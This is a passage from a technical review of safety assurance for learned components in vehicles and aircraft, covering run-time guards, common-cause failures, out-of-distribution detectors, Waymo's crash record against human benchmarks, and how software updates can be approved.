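The method also assumes that points within a cell are equally likely and that the estimates for different cells are independent. For images, there are far too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from these, and test only a random sample of cells. They applied this version to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six kinds of object and to a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs. For the robot, they also tried training on deliberately altered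 images to make the network more robust. The standard detection score fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) calculate how other evidence changes the miss rate that tests have to demonstrate, instead of using a prior for the probability of failure on demand. In their hypothetical example, a car in Germany may overlook at most 0.2% of stop signs without a warning, and the developers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. If they rely on tests alone, they must observe fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images of stop signs.

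They then add further evidence one piece at a time.

| Evidence added | Miss rate that the tests must demonstrate |
|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of uses fall outside the operational design domain | 0.15% |
| A run-time check catches at least 30% of the misses | 0.21% |
| A position check detects about half of the uses outside the domain | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

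Where evidence is lacking, the calculation assumes the worst case, in which the network always fails outside its domain and every wrong label hides a miss. If the developers use tests alone but allow for 0.1% wrong labels, there must be fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149. With 1% wrong labels, a lower rate than in many well-known test sets, no test result could show that the network meets the 0.2% target.

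The 30% for the run-time check comes from an assumed test in which it caught 85 of about 200 misses. The 0.05% has a weaker basis because it partly depends on expert judgement about how drivers will use the car. Kläs and colleagues also recommend programs that detect unfamiliar inputs, but would give the more advanced ones no numerical credit. Measuring how well they work would require a representative sample of everything outside the domain, which nobody can collect.

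### Letting safe operation support more operation

Developers of automated vehicles often start with a few cars and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. Koopman and Wagner explain in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) that only large-scale use can remove the uncertainty about a vehicle's safety, but that this uncertainty makes large-scale use hard to justify.

Bishop and colleagues show how each period of safe operation can justify the next, a process they call bootstrapping. The assessor chooses a required chance of avoiding any mishap and uses h to calculate how much further operation the record supports. With h = 0.92 and a required chance of 95%, the system can run for about five times as long as it already has, so a fixed fleet that has run for two months without a mishap can continue for another ten.

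A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so t years without a mishap support only another (√6 − 1)t years, or about 1.45t. If the factory suddenly quadruples its output after five years, the supported period drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes about three years to recover. Bishop and colleagues suggest expanding production in steps to limit such drops.

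Another example is a car for ordinary roads, which is unlikely to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0. The developer is 80% confident that the car causes at most one accident in 100 million kilometres and wants a 90% chance of no accidents in the next stage. Each stage without an accident can then support three times as much operation as the total so far. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. These 13 car-months support another 39, so the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

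This works only while the total distance is small. Even if the developer were certain of the accident rate, the chance of having no accident would fall below 90% after about 10.5 million kilometres. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 10,000 kilometres a month, would cover that distance in about a month. By then, the developer needs evidence of a lower accident rate.

A single mishap also ends the process, because it proves that the probability of failure on demand is not 0. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a mishap would be a strong warning sign. In later use, a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will inevitably have some accidents, and the method cannot yet deal with them. If the network is retrained, the earlier record supports the new version only if the developer can show that retraining has not made it worse.

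Early users take most of the risk. Strigini (2025) illustrated this in a workshop talk with an invented example. Nine in ten new airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, and the rest have one once in 100 flights. A passenger who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces an accident risk of about 1 in 1,000. If the model completes 1,000 flights safely, the risk for the next passenger falls to about 1.5 in 10 million. If the accident rate of the less safe models is unknown, the conservative figure after 1,000 safe flights is about 4 in 100,000.

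That is a problem under Koopman's condition that no identifiable group should face a substantial increase in risk. Early passengers are one such group, and pedestrians in the streets where the first cars drive are another. Unlike the passengers, the pedestrians usually cannot agree to take part.

Defenders of bootstrapping can reply that the first stages involve few people and that someone has to be first. The total risk is also limited, because a component that is fault-free with probability h has at most a 1 − h chance of ever causing a mishap, however many stages follow. This limit does not make the distribution of risk any fairer. A developer can protect early users by starting on closed roads or with trained safety drivers, but that weakens the evidence for later stages, since the method requires past and future demands to have the same operational profile.

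### Where a defensible h could come from

The calculation does not correct for an exaggerated h. If an assessor uses 0.95 where the evidence supports only 0.5, the calculated guarantee for ten times the tested period is 96% instead of 60%.

Thorough development has not always justified high confidence. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability*, they add the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how wrong an assessment made before operation can be.

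One way to obtain h is to count how often similar assessments have proved right. An assessor who starts by treating all success rates as equally likely would need 18 comparable components, all fault-free, to justify an h of 0.95 for the next one, and 98 to justify 0.99. These numbers are hard to reach because nobody can directly observe that a component has no faults. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed an experiment to test whether confidence based on software standards leads to correct predictions of failure-free operation. A similar experiment for learned components would need many networks built to the same standard, and the aviation standard for them is still a draft.

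A proof offers a better basis when a network has few inputs and a clear specification. The assessor then only has to ask whether the specification describes safe behaviour, whether the verifier is correct, and whether the vehicle runs the network that was verified. Competitions that test verifiers on problems with known answers provide some data on whether verifiers are correct. Whether the specification describes safe behaviour can be harder to establish, as the collisions involving the ACAS Xu networks showed.

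For a neural network that processes camera images in traffic, the most promising support for a high h may come from outside the network. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests basing prior confidence on simple safety subsystems that avoid machine learning, such as one that stops the vehicle. Engineers can verify these by conventional methods. Bishop and colleagues consider this plausible for a vehicle in a mine or factory, where detecting an obstacle and braking may be enough. They would not make the same claim for ordinary roads, where dangerous situations can be hard to recognise and braking does not always prevent an accident.

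## Arguments that guard the component instead of trusting it

A guard is a separate mechanism that checks or limits a learned component at run time and can switch to a safe alternative. If the guard stops every dangerous action, the developer doesn't have to show in the safety case that the network is reliable, but does have to prove claims about the guard, the switch and the fallback. Engineers can often build these three parts by conventional methods. Kurd and Kelly allowed for this approach in goal G5, which accepts output monitors and bounds.

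### Four architectures

An output check compares each command from the network with safety limits before passing it on. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the general form for aircraft, in which a controller that is hard to verify, such as a human pilot or a neural network, issues commands. A monitor that engineers can inspect changes any command that would break a limit. One example is Auto GCAS, which contains no machine learning and takes over when a fighter aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes other checks, which range from comparing lidar and stereo camera distances to applying a full set of equations for safe driving.

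A "safety bag" is any architecture that prevents a network failure from putting the whole system in a hazardous state. Winther and Fredriksen prefer safety bags that monitor the system's state, such as the pressure in a vessel, to ones that monitor the network's output. An output monitor blocks every command it cannot verify as safe, even one that is better than a conventional controller's, whereas a state monitor intervenes only when the system approaches a limit.

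The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one. The high-performance controller runs the system until the system's state nears the edge of the region from which the verified controller can still recover. A decision module then switches control to the verified controller. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, uses a similar approach called run-time assurance.

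Diverse channels are two or more components that do the same job by different means, such as different sensors, networks or training data. The system compares or combines their outputs.

| Architecture | Guard | Switch | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output check | Its limits exclude every dangerous command in the current situation | No command bypasses the check | The substitute command is safe |
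| Safety bag that watches the state | Its sensors reveal every approach to a dangerous state | It acts in the time left | Shutdown, or another prepared action, reaches a safe state |
| Simplex and run-time assurance | It knows which states the simple controller can recover from | It hands over control before the system leaves those states | The simple controller keeps the system safe after any handover |
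| Diverse channels | The channels rarely fail on the same demand | The method of combining answers does not add errors of its own | A safe action exists when the channels disagree |

In every case, the network must also be unable to disable its own protection. For example, a network that overloads a shared computer could delay the guard. Under IEC 61508, as *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains, engineers analyse failures that have a common cause or spread between the network and the guard, and remove their root causes. If the network and the guard are sufficiently independent, engineers may treat the network as unrelated to safety, and the integrity level originally assigned to it then applies to the guard.

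### Acting in time, and not too often

Suppose a network controls a reactor vessel whose pressure must stay below 10 bar and can rise by up to 0.2 bar a second. A guard reads the pressure once a second and triggers a relief valve that takes four seconds to open. After a reading just below the trigger level, the pressure could therefore rise by another 1 bar, so the guard must trigger at 9 bar. If the pressure could rise by 2 bar a second, the trigger would have to be at 0 bar and the network could never run the plant.

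Winther and Fredriksen accept that whether a safety bag is viable depends on how fast the system can change state. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) adds that existing monitors mostly look for wrong outputs from the learned component, rather than for signs that the system is about to violate its safety requirements. A system can violate those requirements even when the component's output is correct, as when SMIRK detected a running pedestrian immediately but could not stop in time.

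How often the guard has to act also matters. Winther and Fredriksen consider replacing the ordinary controller with AI in a plant that already has an independent, verified safety function. They keep the old controller as a fallback so that the AI does not trigger the safety function too often, and they class this as a matter of reliability, not safety.

That classification is too lenient. If the safety function has a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ and the plant creates a demand once in ten years, the function fails when needed about once in 10,000 years. If the AI creates a demand every month, the function fails about once in 83 years. The safety case therefore needs a limit on how often the AI creates a demand.

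### When the network and the guard fail together

Take a network that fails in one critical encounter in 1,000, and a guard that, tested alone on the same kinds of encounter, also misses one in 1,000. The chance that both fail is

P(network fails) × P(guard fails, given that the network has failed).

If the failures are independent, the second factor is simply the guard's own failure rate, and the result is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

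Now suppose one encounter in 1,000 is hard for both the network and the guard, perhaps because a pedestrian in dark clothes is crossing in heavy rain at night. Each fails in half of these encounters and in about one in 2,000 of the others, so each still has an overall failure rate of 10⁻³. But half of the network's failures now occur in hard encounters, where the guard misses half of them. The two therefore fail together about once in 4,000 encounters, which is 250 times the rate obtained by multiplying their separate failure rates.

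Even a much weaker connection would invalidate the claim. If the guard cannot detect 1% of the network's failures, the combined failure rate is at least 10⁻⁵.

To show by direct testing, at 95% confidence, that the guard misses at most one network failure in 1,000, engineers need to observe 2,995 network failures, and the guard must catch them all. If the network fails once in 1,000 encounters, collecting that many failures takes about 3 million encounters, as many as it takes to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ for the complete system. Engineers can produce failures artificially, but then they have to show that these resemble the real ones.

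Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplication "simplistic". They accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, and cite evidence that groups of perception networks outperform their members. But it is hard to show how much diversity helps in a particular case, because no feasible test can establish full independence. Butler and Finelli pointed out in 1993 that experiments with separately written programs had already contradicted the assumption of independence.

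Image networks also share failures. In Guo's study, all 66 classifiers misclassified some correctly labelled pictures of a single object. If their errors had been independent, practically no image would have been misclassified by all of them, even if each classifier had been wrong half the time.

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) measures the effect for a network and a guard that were designed quite differently. The network drove a simulated car through a city, while the guard used lidar and conventional software to track objects ahead and trigger emergency braking. The researchers saved five versions of the network during training and ran each through 2,400 test scenarios, with and without the guard. The table compares two versions, averaged over four levels of traffic.

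| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the guard | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Share of those crashes that the guard prevents | 75% | 58% |
| Crashes per km with the guard | 0.154 | 0.174 |

Further training made the network safer on its own but made the car more dangerous when the guard was in use. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the guard could prevent, so the guard could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. An engineer who combined the crash rate of the network's fifth version with the guard's earlier success rate would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, 39% below the actual rate.

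Terrosi and colleagues do not expect these numbers to apply to real cars, because their car was still crashing every few kilometres. But their result is an example of an effect that a safety argument cannot assume is absent. It also counts against Winther and Fredriksen's claim that a guarded network may keep learning in service because the guard treats it as a black box. That claim holds for a guard that handles every hazard, but with a partial guard, engineers have to test the whole system again after each retraining.

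Combining channels can also add failures. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radars and lidar. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the radar detected the victim, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system's classification then switched repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle, other and unknown, because the individual classifiers' outputs changed and the software prioritised different sensors at different times. As a result, the tracking software never determined where the victim was going.

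An assessor can avoid the assumption of independence if the guard is simple enough to be possibly free of faults. A fault-free guard handles hard encounters as well as easy ones. In the worst case, a faulty guard fails whenever the network does. The combined failure rate is then at most

P(network fails) × P(guard has a fault).

If a network has a failure rate of 10⁻³ and there is 99% confidence that its guard is fault-free, multiplying the failure rate by the remaining 1% doubt gives a system failure rate of 10⁻⁵. This calculation requires that the network's failure rate not depend on whether the guard has a fault, and that "fault-free" cover the guard's sensors and the fallback. It works much better when the guard is a pressure switch than when it is a second neural network.

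### How well out-of-distribution detectors work

Developers often guard image networks with out-of-distribution detectors, which reject inputs that differ too much from the training data. SMIRK's anomaly check is one such detector. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares an out-of-distribution detector with two other guards on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing.

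The first guard uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check that the aircraft is within part of the operational design domain. The out-of-distribution detector rejects images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, visual complexity) or number of edges. The last guard compares activity inside the network with the activity recorded during correct detections. The final column below is derived from the published results on 2,212 simulated images.

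| Guard | Network errors caught | Correct results rejected, as a share of all images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution detector | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal activity | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the three guards rejected 41% of all images and caught almost half of the errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. An image that passed all three guards was only slightly more likely to have a correct result than any other image.

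The comparison somewhat understates the guards' performance. The test set includes positions outside the operational design domain, where rejection is the right response even if the network happens to succeed. Dario and colleagues also deliberately chose a simple out-of-distribution detector. Even so, they conclude that the system would be available too rarely for safety-critical use.

The detector did better on deliberately corrupted images, though not consistently. With the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of images and the detector rejected every image. With a moderate blur resembling frosted glass, the network failed on 39% of images, and the detector caught only about 16% of those failures.

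A network can get familiar images wrong and unfamiliar ones right, so Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a guard to predict whether a detector has missed a person. The guard compares the detector's internal activity with that of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and rejects the image when the two do not match.

On ordinary photographs, the unguarded detector found 64.3% of the people. With three established out-of-distribution methods, each set to a 5% false alarm rate, it found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people in the images they accepted. With the new guard, this figure rose to 84.5%. For pictures with rain, snow or fog, it was 71.4% with the new guard and 67.3% to 68.3% with the other three methods.

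A learned guard needs its own safety argument. The new guard from Zimmermann and colleagues is a real improvement, but the detector still missed about one in six people in the ordinary images that the guard accepted. They also trained the guard on the same photographs as the detector, so both could fail on unusual people who don't appear in those photographs.

### A guarded aircraft on a runway

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) works through a complete example, an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network of about 100 layers uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the nose wheel's distance from the centre line and the aircraft's heading error. A conventional controller then steers. The claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centre line.

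The guard is a statistical model that calculates the probability that this claim is true while the aircraft moves. It divides the runway's width into nine strips and estimates how likely the wheel is to be in each. Its inputs are the network's estimates, earlier positions, a check for unusual images, and the output of a second classifier, made of 280 decision trees, applied to the same image. The sum of the probabilities for the strips within 2 metres is what Asaadi and colleagues call an assurance measure. The model also predicts this probability about two seconds ahead.

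If the model estimates at least a 30% chance that the aircraft is beyond 2 metres, the guard treats the claim as false. The system uses the measure to choose between continuing, slowing down and stopping. Industrial partners set the 30% threshold using engineering judgement, weighing the danger of leaving the runway against the drawbacks of stopping too often. The threshold guides action under uncertainty but does not limit the failure rate to any particular value.

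The guard performed well in a flight simulator. The table compares it with simply checking whether the network's own distance estimate exceeds 2 metres.

| Network trained in | Test conditions | Positions beyond 2 m recognised: network / guard | Positions within 2 m accepted: network / guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 07:30 | 95% / 100% | 85% / 100% |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 10:15 | 87% / 100% | 83% / 100% |
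| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% / 100% | 87% / 100% |
| Clear weather | Clear, 11:45 | 20% / 80% | 100% / 98% |
| Clear weather | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% / 99% | 100% / 80% |

The last row is the strongest case for using a guard. A network trained only in clear weather detected almost none of the dangerous positions under cloud, while the guard detected nearly all of them. However, the guard also raised a false alarm at one in five safe positions. The model works in steps of a third of a second, so false alarms at that rate could repeatedly interrupt the aircraft unless the system waited for several alarms in a row.

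The guard's classifier and the network use the same camera to view the runway, so dirt on the lens could mislead both. Asaadi and colleagues describe their validation as not exhaustive and leave the reliability of the guard's software to later work. Their example shows how to turn a claim in a safety case into a quantity that a machine can act on, but the evidence for the guard is still black-box testing in simulation.

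### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen argue that developers put too much effort into making AI itself safe. Constraints that make a network easier to assure also limit what it can do, and the assurance may still be inadequate. They would first look for a design in which safety does not depend on the network. In a car, AI could provide smooth cruise control while simple rules and a radar or lidar prevent collisions. To keep the car in its lane, they suggest a cable in the road that its sensors can follow.

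Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that attempts to make AI trustworthy are intrinsically difficult and typically provide little credible assurance. They want engineers to treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and to build the rest of the system accordingly.

The opposing argument is that conventional guards may not work for perception. Dario and colleagues point out that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks. If only a network can recognise the danger, a conventional guard cannot detect when to intervene, so the safety case has to include evidence about the network itself. Methods such as AMLAS exist for that purpose.

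Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the problem and distinguish two situations. A drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain airspace can have a fully assured guard, because a conventional navigation system can check its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. A self-driving car is different if its guard checks manoeuvres against a network-generated map of the surroundings. If the network misses a pedestrian, the map shows an empty road and the guard approves the manoeuvre.

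A guard with cruder sensors can cover part of this gap. Bloomfield and Rushby (*Models are Central to AI Assurance*, 2024) think engineers could provide strong assurance for radar-based emergency braking in a narrow domain, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But the system may brake needlessly or harshly, cause a collision from behind, and do nothing about other hazards. In American Automobile Association tests, current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections.

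In SMIRK, a guard that braked for every object on the radar would miss few pedestrians, but it would bring back the dangerous ghost braking that the network is meant to prevent. Braking is therefore not always a safe fallback, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range without stopping it, and an assured shutdown system takes over if both fail. In a car, the main network might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A second learned system, which detects only an unidentified obstacle, changes lanes as a precaution, so the emergency brake does not have to stop the car abruptly. The only claim needed for the second system is that it makes emergency braking rare enough to tolerate.

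This arrangement makes the brake more acceptable but does not help with hazards that the brake cannot detect. For those hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several assured guards, each for a narrow kind of driving, and a detector that selects the right one. They expect the detector to need machine learning, although its task would be simple. Another option is to change what the system has to do, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track so that it no longer has to recognise other road users.

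The case for safe use of AI is strongest where conventional sensors can detect the danger and a safe fallback exists, as in a reactor or a fenced-off airspace. Winther and Fredriksen concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving. For guards that themselves use AI, Bloomfield and Rushby ask that they be diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". If a guard uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians, engineers would need the same kinds of evidence about that network that the guard was supposed to make unnecessary.

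## Evidence from systems in service

A system in service operates under its real operational profile, which test sets and simulators only approximate. Its service record also reflects everything that keeps it safe, including the guards, the fallback and any people who assist it. But the worst failures are rare, so useful evidence about them takes a long time to collect.

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. The vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they match American drivers' rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra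 and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would support the equivalent claim about injuries.

### Which fleets have driven far enough

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It was already driving over 4 million miles a week in March, so it must have passed 275 million in early July.

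No other fleet is known to have driven nearly as many driverless miles as Waymo's. Most companies do not publish their driverless mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Tesla's driverless cars had covered only about 380,000 miles by late July, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026).

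Waymo's mileage does not meet RAND's condition, which requires no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

RAND's national rate is also a poor match for city taxis. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reports that human drivers in four urban areas, excluding freeways, were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That rate would mean about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo had been involved in only one, its rate would be lower than the human rate with 95% confidence. With two, the confidence would be just under 95%.

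Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had a one in three chance of driving that far without one. The evidence therefore does not yet support the claim that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

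### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The evidence about injuries is much stronger. The table compares Waymo's crashes up to June 2026 with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance, regardless of fault. Some counts and all the intervals are calculated from Waymo's published figures, and the intervals do not account for uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
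|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% (85–97%) |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Motorcyclist crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% (64–92%) |

Waymo's own researchers make this comparison, using methods they have published in peer-reviewed journals. An earlier Waymo study of 56.7 million miles found similar reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists.

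The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, the crash rate is one per 200 miles, but the crashed-vehicle rate is one per 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would therefore make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

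Newer human-driven cars are a stricter benchmark, because many have automatic emergency braking. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over about 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Modern safety equipment in human-driven cars would therefore reduce this difference very little.

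### What independent analysts found

Teoh and colleagues used the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. These include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. The three researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They found that only 22% of the 736 crashes they assessed would have been reported, even with the doubtful cases included.

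| Crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo per million miles | Human drivers per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Running into the car ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

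The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. Waymo reported 372 driverless crashes in the period, and the researchers counted 64, which put Waymo's crash rate 68% below the human rate. Counting all 372 would have put it 83% above. But the difference would disappear only if they had wrongly excluded about 139 of the other 308. Only 16% of the reports they judged too minor showed police involvement, so errors on that scale are unlikely.

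Small numbers of crashes make it hard to check Koopman's condition that no identifiable group should face a substantial increase in risk. The cyclist figure is based on three crashes and is compatible with anything from a large reduction to a large increase. Waymo's later data are more reassuring for cyclists. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was slightly above the human rate, but was based on only two crashes.

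*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. A language model sorted crash descriptions from all companies into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes among driverless cars was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human-driven cars, depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share, although the model's sorting errors could explain that difference in some versions of the analysis.

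Such a comparison cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often. It also provides little information about companies other than Waymo, because Waymo accounted for 455 of the 456 crashes under the stricter definition of driverless operation.

These analyses are independent of Waymo's researchers but still rely on its data. The IIHS rates use Waymo's mileage figures, and the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang found that in 18% of crashes where an airbag deployed, the description omitted the airbag and the model classed the crash as too minor to report.

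### Why the comparison may be unfair

Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. The published comparison excludes freeways, and the cities get little or no snow. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for this because the traffic estimates are annual averages. The results therefore apply to these cities and roads, and a new city with icy winters would need its own evidence.

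The benchmark can also vary greatly within one city. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS calculate 1.27. Waymo concentrates on the denser streets where it operates and adds injuries not reported to the police. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and doesn't add unreported injuries.

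Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. A comparison deliberately unfavorable to Waymo includes every injury crash it reports (0.67 per million miles) but only police-reported injury crashes for human drivers (1.49 per million miles, according to IIHS). Waymo's rate is still about 55% lower. The exact reduction is uncertain, but unreported crashes and the choice of streets are unlikely to explain all of it.

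Crashes are also less likely to injure someone when a car is empty, and about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. Jang found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in how often crashes caused an injury. Waymo replies that its reduction in airbag deployments is just as large, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

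The effect of remote assistance is harder to separate. When a Waymo car meets an unusual situation, it can request information from a person. NHTSA's data do not distinguish this assistance from remote control of the vehicle, so the crash record reflects the performance of the software and the remote staff together. If Waymo halved its remote staff, the earlier record would no longer be direct evidence about the service.

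### From the vehicle to the network

A low crash rate is not enough to establish how reliable the learned component is, because other defences also prevent collisions. In the earlier hypothetical pedestrian budget, the network is allowed to miss one critical encounter in 1,000 because other defences prevent 90% of the resulting collisions. A network that misses one in 100 would lead to the same collision rate if the other defences prevented 99%. But if a developer moved that weaker network to the car whose defences prevent only 90%, that car's collision rate would increase tenfold, even though both cars had equally good records before the change.

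To assess the network itself, developers need a record of every miss, including those that caused no harm because another sensor or a guard intervened. Crash statistics contain only the cases in which every defence failed. They can help show that the whole vehicle meets its acceptance criterion, such as a positive risk balance, but not that the network meets the limit derived from that criterion.

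### Software updates

Waymo combines the results of all its software versions because each version alone has driven too few miles for statistical comparisons. It also points out that studies of emergency braking often combine several manufacturers' systems. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring the overall effect on road safety, but it can hide a dangerous update.

Suppose a new version caused serious-injury crashes as often as human drivers do. It would cause about two in its first 10 million miles. Adding these to Waymo's three would still leave the combined rate 92% below the human rate.

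Testing each version separately takes time even for a large fleet. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about three and a half weeks without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that a version causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers. For fatal crashes, using the IIHS benchmark, it would need about 34 weeks, so a developer that replaces its software every month could not show this for any single version.

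Evidence about an old version can support a new one if the developer limits how much worse the new one could be. For the same operational profile,

pfd of new version ≤ pfd of old version + r,

where r is the probability that the new version fails on a demand that the old one handles safely. If service experience supports a pfd of 10⁻³ for the old version, and tests show that r is at most 10⁻⁴, the new version's pfd is at most 1.1 × 10⁻³. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 representative encounters in which the new version never fails where the old one succeeded.

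Developers can collect that many comparisons by replaying recorded encounters, but the people in a recording do not react if the new version brakes earlier than the old one did. A simulator can reproduce their reactions if its model of their behaviour is accurate. Developers can also run the new version in the background without letting it control the car, or install it in a few cars first and expand by bootstrapping.

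Another approach is to express the comparison as a level of confidence. If an assessor is 95% confident that the old version meets its limit and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, confidence that the new version meets the limit is at least 85%, because the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15% in the worst case. Repeated updates therefore lower the confidence that can be claimed unless new evidence restores it.

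Waymo bases its safety argument mainly on its release process. It tests every new version against acceptance criteria and uses the crash record to check whether that process works. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of releases as well as the number of miles, so a long record with few releases is weak evidence that the process will catch the next bad update.

### Approving changes in advance

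American medical device regulation offers a formal way to handle updates. Since December 2022 the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again each time. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 for devices that use AI, a plan has three parts:

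- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the acceptance criteria
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls those risks

The plan for a hypothetical network that finds tumours in X-ray images might allow retraining on images from additional scanner models. The protocol could require the new version to find at least as many tumours as the approved one for every scanner, with no more false alarms. If the new version fails, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. A change that the plan does not describe, such as using the network for a different disease, generally needs a new application.

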